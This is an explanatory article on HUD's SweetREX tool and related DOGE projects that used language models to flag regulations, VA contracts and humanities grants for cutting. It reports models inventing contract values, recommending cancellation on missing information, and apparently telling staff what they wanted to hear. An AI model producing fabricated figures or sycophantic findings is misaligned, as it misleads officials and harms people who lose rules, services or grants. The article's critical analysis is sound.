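Federal regulations come in parts, and each part contains numbered sections. The released documents, HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool*, describe a process that mostly handles one section at a time:

1. Software finds the statutes that the online code of regulations cites as the authority for the part and the section, and downloads their text.
2. A language model compares the section with that text and reports whether the section is "statutorily required", yes or no. It can also mark single clauses for deletion. Its prompt runs to more than 8,000 words.
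3. Policy staff go through the findings in a spreadsheet and mark each one "agree", "disagree" or "exclude". Lawyers then review the result.
4. The software drafts the repeal notices. One version is a proposed rule, which invites public comment first. The other is a direct final rule, a faster route for changes that nobody is likely to oppose.
5. After the comment period, the software groups the comments by argument and drafts the final rule for staff to edit.

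The main account of what happened at HUD is a July 2025 Washington Post article, reposted in *DOGE Builds AI Tool* (JL, 2025). It describes a "DOGE AI Deregulation Decision Tool", which appears to be SweetREX or a close relative. According to a DOGE presentation dated July 1, the tool had completed "decisions on 1,083 regulatory sections" at HUD in under two weeks. Three employees confirmed that an AI tool had reviewed hundreds of lines of regulations, and perhaps more than 1,000. HUD's spokesperson said the agency had completed no decisions.

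One employee who took part said the tool made several errors. In a couple of places it reported that a regulation went beyond the statute, when the regulation was correct and "the AI read the language wrong." This is one person's account, and neither it nor the released slides give an error rate. A table in the slides marks "DOGE ai" as "yes" and "Other ai" as "no" on all 13 features it compares, but accuracy isn't one of them.

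### Repeal as the default

Under the instructions, proposed eliminations are "the default case", and staff who disagree have to explain why. The effort involved depends on which way a reviewer wants to go:

| Model's finding | Reviewer's decision | Explanation the reviewer writes | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not required | Delete | None | Policy review of the section ends |
| Not required | Keep | Three to four sentences | Look for clauses to delete |
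| Required | Keep | None | Look for clauses to delete |
| Required | Delete | About one sentence | Policy review of the section ends |

Writing three or four sentences to save a useful rule is little work, but it adds up over hundreds of rows, and a reviewer who is behind schedule can clear a proposed deletion by choosing "agree". The last column may matter more, because sections that survive get a second search for things to cut, while sections marked for deletion don't get one for reasons to keep them.

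An administration is entitled to want fewer rules, and this one had ordered agencies to repeal ten for every new one. But the default also affects what happens when a reviewer can't tell why a section exists, perhaps because its author has left. The easiest response then is to let the section be repealed.

### Required, or only permitted?

The finding that starts the process is narrow. A statute can require, forbid, or merely permit a regulation, and many regulations are in the last group. Congress typically gives an agency a job and lets it make the rules it needs to do that job. HUD's founding statute, for example, lets the secretary make such rules "as may be necessary".

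Suppose the statute behind the invented household benefit requires an agency to support households with low incomes and provides that it "may" issue regulations on how to count income. The agency used that power to exclude the first $200 that each worker earns. A model would be correct to mark this exclusion as not required by the statute. If the agency then lawfully deletes it, the countable income of the household with wages of $1,300 and $1,000 rises from $1,900 to $2,300, and the household loses the benefit.

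In its presentation, DOGE sorted all federal regulations into three groups: 38% that statutes require, 12% that agencies need although no statute requires them, and 50% that are neither required nor needed. DOGE therefore expected agencies to need only about one in five of the regulations that no statute requires. The Washington Post article notes that the source of these figures is unclear.

Reviewing rules one section at a time creates another problem. A statute might order an agency to set safety standards for rental housing but leave the details to the agency, which covers them in ten sections. If a model is asked of each section whether the statute requires it, the model could correctly answer "no" all ten times. But if the agency then dropped all ten sections, it would be breaking the law because it would no longer have the standards the statute requires.

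The model also needs to be given the right law. The slide on inputs lists only statutory text, which the software finds through citations in the code of regulations. A duty from a court order, a settlement or a statute missing from those citations would not reach the model this way. Reviewers could choose "exclude" for a section with a special history, such as one formally negotiated with affected groups, but they had to know that history themselves. A tool such as STARA could help find the missing provisions, but it wouldn't help decide which of the permitted rules are worth having.

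### Law and cost in one list

The instructions also give nine criteria for "determining compliance". DOGE derived them from a February 2025 executive order and from *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision that told courts to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. They cover three quite different questions:

| Question | Grounds for flagging a regulation |
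|---|---|
| Is it lawful? | It lacks a clear basis in the best reading of the statute; it raises serious constitutional concerns; Congress unlawfully delegated the power behind it; it addresses a major issue without clear authorisation; it treats people differently by race |
| Is it worth the cost? | Its costs to private parties appear to outweigh its public benefits; it impedes innovation or economic development; it unduly burdens small businesses |
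| Does it add anything? | It only restates the statute |

A lawyer can check an answer about legality against the statute, but an answer about cost needs evidence on what the rule costs, whom it protects and how often. Apart from statutory text, the slides mention only a "basic economic impact" that would be part of the later drafts and a more complex analysis to follow in a month or so. A model that judged costs at the review stage would therefore have had little evidence beyond what it learned in training. Since the instructions call all nine items tests of compliance, a reviewer could easily mistake an opinion about cost for a finding that the rule is unlawful.

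Two of the criteria also make it easy to flag a regulation, either as lacking a clear basis if it goes further than the statute's wording or as redundant if it stays close to that wording. A regulation avoids both flags only if it adds useful detail while staying within the best reading of the statute, which is a difficult legal judgment. A former Labor Department official told FedScoop that a language model can't make reasoned judgments of this kind because *Loper Bright* only vaguely describes how Congress may delegate power. That may be too pessimistic about current models, but lawyers also disagree about the best reading of a statute.

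### How many mistakes would reviewers catch?

Nobody has published the error rate of SweetREX or of the people who reviewed its findings, so these numbers are only illustrative. If 10% of the 1,083 findings were wrong, there would be about 108 errors. If reviewers caught 80% of those, about 22 would remain. Because of these errors, the agency would keep some rules for no good reason and repeal others by mistake.

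A catch rate of 80% is probably too high, because people tend to accept a machine's answer too readily, which psychologists call automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, and some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

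| Share of errors that reviewers catch | Errors left out of 108 |
|---|---|
| 80% (assumed) | 22 |
| 46% (very experienced radiologists) | 59 |
| 20% (inexperienced radiologists) | 87 |

Reading a regulation is not much like reading a mammogram, so the lower rows show only how much the outcome depends on the reviewers. The radiologists at least were not told to treat the suggestion as the default. Staff involvement did not guarantee correct decisions in Michigan's unemployment system either.

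Time is another constraint. At fifteen minutes each, 1,083 sections would take one person about 271 hours, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work. DOGE estimated that agencies would normally need 3.6 million hours to remove 100,000 regulations, or 36 hours each, and that its tool would save 93% of that time. That would leave about two and a half hours per regulation for everything, including legal research, drafting and public comments.

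Mistakes in this kind of review are also likely to come in groups. The software attaches the same part-level statutes to every section in a part, so a model that misreads one statute may repeat the mistake in a dozen rows. A reviewer who sees twelve matching findings could find the agreement reassuring.

An agency could measure how often its reviewers catch the model's errors at little expense. It could plant some findings that lawyers know to be wrong and count how many the reviewers mark "agree". It could also have reviewers read a sample of sections and record their own view before they see the model's. One expert at an event that GovExec covered in July 2025 worried that officials would rely on an answer because the system seems confident in it, and either test would show how often that happens.

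### Does the prompt tilt the answer?

A model asked for rules to delete may find more of them than one asked a neutral question. FedScoop's source for the documents raised this concern, pointing out that models tend to produce whatever result the user seems to want. Waldon et al. and Purushothama et al. give it some support, since both found that rewording a legal question can change a model's answer. Neither experiment used a prompt that asked for repeal.

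A federal court dealt with a more closely related case in May 2026. DOGE staff had cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, worth over $100 million. To produce reasons, one of them submitted grant descriptions to ChatGPT with a standard prompt that did not define "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), the term it was about. According to the Authors Guild (2026), one of the plaintiffs, ChatGPT labelled studies of ancient Jewish texts, the persecution of Uyghurs in China and the plastics industry as DEI. CBS News reports that the staff acknowledged they had not looked at any of the applications.

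Judge Colleen McMahon wrote that it "would hardly be surprising" if ChatGPT had inferred what the staff were looking for and supplied it. The poor explanations make this a reasonable inference, but she had no experimental evidence for it. Measuring how much of the result came from the request would require running the same descriptions with a neutral prompt.

The same experiment would work for SweetREX. Someone could run the 1,083 sections through it once with DOGE's prompt and once with a prompt that asks for the best legal case for keeping each section, then count how many findings change. If 5% changed, the prompt would be a minor worry, but if 40% did, the findings would mostly reflect what the prompt asked for. Outsiders can't run this test because HUD has not released the full prompt. It blacked out the contents of a slide titled "Establishing a High Threshold for Compliance".

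### A contract review that read only the first pages

The prompts from another DOGE project are public. In early 2025, the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had 30 days to review all its contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a DOGE software engineer, wrote a program that used a language model to mark contracts as "munchable", meaning the department could cancel them. ProPublica obtained the code and asked experts in AI and government procurement to examine it.

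The model saw only the first 10,000 characters of each document, which usually meant the first few pages. It had to decide from these whether the contract directly supported patient care, whether VA staff could do the work themselves and whether the price was reasonable. The results included several kinds of error:

- **Invented amounts.** The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth only thousands. Together that would come to more than $37 billion. The correct values were available in a public database.
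- **Undefined terms.** It marked internet service for VA offices as munchable because connectivity is several steps removed from patient care.
- **Missing information counted against the contract.** For one contract, the model filled in every field as "not found" and still recommended cancelling it, on the grounds that nothing showed it to be essential. The contract covered maintenance of the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients safely.

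The ceiling lift case resembles Robodebt, where the government treated a lack of payslips as proof of a debt. The way the prompt was revised may have made such results more likely. ProPublica found that every clarification added in response to past errors dealt with contracts the model had failed to flag. Lavingia thought one group of instructions was probably added after a colleague complained that the program wasn't aggressive enough. If people correct a tool only when it cuts too little, it will drift towards cutting too much, even if nobody intends it to.

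Lavingia accepted that the program made mistakes and blamed a lack of time and proper tools. The program cut the documents short because the VA had a contract only for an older model. He also said that he knew other people would vet the list before any final decision, and that VA staff later corrected the wrong amounts. The department has defended using AI to examine contracts as "a commonsense precedent".

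SweetREX was better designed in one respect, because it gave the model the statutes alongside each section. Current models could read most of these contracts in full, so the 10,000-character limit is easy to fix. But a longer extract wouldn't define what "direct patient care" was supposed to include, or show whether a hospital could manage without its ceiling lifts.

### Drafting new rules with Gemini

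Agencies also want AI to help with writing. According to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), the Transportation Department has reportedly been planning to have Google's Gemini draft proposed rules, and it called itself the "point of the spear" of federal AI use. The article also mentions a Treasury Department tool that identifies regulations to rescind and drafts the documents, much as SweetREX was meant to do.

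When a model judges whether a statute requires a section, a reviewer can check its yes-or-no finding against the statute. Drafting is harder to check because a proposed rule comes with pages of explanation, and a model can write a convincing explanation for almost any choice. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* reports that one supporter of the plan dismissed detailed justifications as "word salad", and that some staff feared their job would be to proofread the machine's output. If officials choose a policy and then have Gemini write the reasons, the published reasons won't be the ones that led to the decision.

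The department also has fewer people to do the checking. It has lost about 4,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers, according to AutoConnectedCar's *USDOT Plans on Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Write Regulations* (2026). Mike Horton, the department's former AI chief, compared the plan to having a "high school intern" write regulations. Some officials think the plan is mostly marketing.

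### The case for using AI anyway

Rulebooks accumulate outdated text because agencies have good reasons to write new rules but little reason to revisit old ones. References to abolished programmes and repealed laws stay for decades. In 2020 the Department of Health and Human Services used an AI tool to look for such text in its regulations, and reported nearly 300 broken citations. Few people would object to repairing those. The National Academy of Public Administration has also published an argument that software able to read rules could help agencies review old ones and find duplication.

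Supporters of DOGE's tool add that people can't do this work fast enough. The Committee to Unleash Prosperity's *AI Tool Will Help DOGE Eat Federal Regulations* cites the estimate of 3.6 million hours. James Burnham, DOGE's former chief attorney, called AI "one logical strategy" for making progress within a single presidential term. The slides repeatedly state that agency staff make every decision and that lawyers edit every document.

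This argument has some merit. A wrong finding has to get past a policy reviewer, a lawyer and usually the public before it leads to a repeal, and commenters who depend on a rule are often good at explaining its purpose. The 22 errors in the illustration are therefore an upper limit on mistaken repeals if those later checks work. The checks work less well for direct final rules, because people have to notice the change and object in time.

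States have tried this too. In 2020, Ohio began using a tool from Deloitte to search its administrative code for outdated and duplicated text. In 2024 Jon Husted, then lieutenant governor, credited the effort with removing about 2.2 million words. In Virginia, Governor Glenn Youngkin ordered a review of all state regulations with AI agents in July 2025. State agencies had already cut regulatory requirements by roughly 27% before the order, so that cut, which supporters sometimes cite, is evidence of what people can do without the agents.

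Word counts are also a weak measure of success, because deleting 2.2 million words of obsolete text makes a code easier to use, but deleting a single sentence about the first $200 of earnings could take a benefit away from thousands of families. A more useful measure would be the share of deletions that a state later had to reverse, but neither state appears to have published that figure.

The same technology could also serve claimants. A model that compared rules with statutes could search for restrictions that no law imposes, like Colorado's Medicaid limits for cancer patients, or protections that Congress required and an agency never wrote. Under SweetREX's instructions, reviewers were to focus on deletions and make substantive additions elsewhere.

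### What reasons must an agency give?

American courts expect an agency to justify a repeal about as carefully as a new rule. The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The government had scrapped a requirement that new cars have either airbags or automatic seatbelts, because it thought many drivers would detach the belts. The Supreme Court held that an agency must examine the relevant evidence and explain how that evidence supports its choice. The repeal was unlawful because the government had never explained why it didn't require airbags instead.

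An agency with this duty can still repeal old rules. In *FCC v. Fox* (2009), the Court held that an agency must acknowledge a change in policy and give good reasons for it, with more detail if people have come to rely on the old policy. The agency need not prove that the new policy is better than the old one. HUD could therefore repeal a permitted rule because its leaders think the rule costs too much, as long as they say so and have evidence.

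Misreading a statute is more dangerous. Under *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), courts judge an agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave, and a decision that rests on a legal mistake can't stand. Suppose SweetREX wrongly reports that a rule exceeds the statute, and HUD repeals the rule for that reason. A court could restore the rule, even if HUD could have made a good case for repealing it because of its cost.

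In court, HUD would have to defend its repeals, but in SweetREX's spreadsheet its staff write three or four sentences about the rules they want to keep and nothing when they agree with a deletion. The reasons for repeal would therefore come mainly from the model. According to one slide, the tool's "evidence-backed flags protect you in court", but that would be true only if a person had checked the evidence and adopted the reasoning.

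The plan for public comments carries a similar risk. Agencies have to respond to significant comments, including unwelcome ones. The slides describe software that sorts comments into arguments, after which staff "select which arguments" belong in the final rule. Sorting could save a lot of work, but an agency that answered only the arguments it liked would risk a lawsuit. The slides estimate that analysing and answering more than 100,000 comments would take ten hours without AI and 0.2 hours with it. The former Labor Department official told FedScoop that the process often took weeks, even for fairly urgent rules.

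No court appears to have ruled on a regulation that an agency repealed on an AI tool's advice. The closest decision is McMahon (2026), on humanities grants, in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. Judge McMahon held that the cancellations violated the First Amendment and the right to equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority over the grants. The plaintiffs also argued that cancelling grants in bulk without considering each one was arbitrary, but that was not one of the three grounds on which they won. The ruling therefore doesn't forbid agencies from using ChatGPT, but it suggests that judges will look at who actually made the decision. That matters for a tool defended on the grounds that staff are in control.

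Former federal officials have warned that courts may overturn rules that agencies made with AI, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*. Proposals for reducing that risk differ mainly in how far they would go:

- **Disclosure.** In 2023 the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, recommended that agencies disclose when they rely on algorithmic tools to review old rules and explain how they used them. It drew on work by the law professor Catherine Sharkey, whose earlier warnings about transparency and accountability appear in The Regulatory Review's *Robots Reviewing Agency Rules* (2021).
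- **Explanation.** Jones and Ünel, in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, treat the reliance on AI itself as a legal question, because greater efficiency may come at the price of transparency.
- **Prohibition.** Skerry (2026), in *Don't Believe the Hype*, sets out the view of the advocacy group Public Citizen that the federal government should not use AI in rulemaking at all.

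A ban would also rule out harmless uses such as finding broken citations. Requiring agencies only to disclose that they used AI would take little effort, but it wouldn't help anyone work out whether a particular finding was wrong. To check a finding, people would need to see the prompt, the statutory text that the model received and its answer.

### What HUD has not disclosed

It isn't clear whether HUD has repealed any rules based on SweetREX's recommendations. FedScoop's source could not tell from the documents, and the Federal Register, where agencies publish their rules, doesn't make it clear either. HUD's public inventory of its AI uses doesn't list the tool. WIRED reported in July 2026 that no US law requires an agency to disclose that it used AI to help write or repeal a regulation.

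HUD withheld more than 100 documents from Democracy Forward. For some, it gave reasons such as "deliberative AI input", relying on an exemption that protects candid discussion among officials. Harper, in *HUD invents an AI FOIA privilege to hide housing policy*, argues that no precedent supports extending the exemption to a chatbot. Mark Fagan, a lecturer at Harvard, told WIRED that agencies should generally say when they use AI to assess policy, but that working through a problem over several prompts can be part of deliberation. Releasing only the final prompt and the findings might satisfy both concerns.

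A lawsuit over the records has not produced a clear answer either. In January 2026 the U.S. Office of Personnel Management (2026), HUD and two other agencies filed a response denying every Democracy Forward allegation they did not specifically admit. Other requests led the Department of Veterans Affairs to release records confirming that it used AI to repeal guidance documents, according to Democracy Forward's *Using AI for Governance and Personnel Decisions*.

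The work seems to have continued in some form. The title of one withheld file refers to a "GPT defined" economic analysis and includes what looks like a November 2025 date. Scott Langmack, who sent the spreadsheets to HUD staff, now describes himself on LinkedIn as executive director of deregulation AI at the White House budget office.

DOGE originally wanted a list of 100,000 regulations to repeal and planned to finish by January 20, 2026. *Trump admin maps out sweeping rollback of regulations* (Revell, 2026) reports that the administration's July 2026 plan targets 702 rules. The units may differ, since one repeal can remove dozens of sections, but the 702 repeals would need to remove an average of more than 140 sections each to reach 100,000. The plan projects savings of $1.5 trillion. DOGE had promised that amount every year from cutting half of all federal regulations, according to *DOGE's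 AI tool misreads law* (Thubron).

HUD could resolve most of this uncertainty by publishing a spreadsheet that shows the model's finding for each of the 1,083 sections, the reviewer's response and what happened to the rule. Lawyers could then check a random sample of 100 sections against the statutes to produce the first estimate of the model's error rate.
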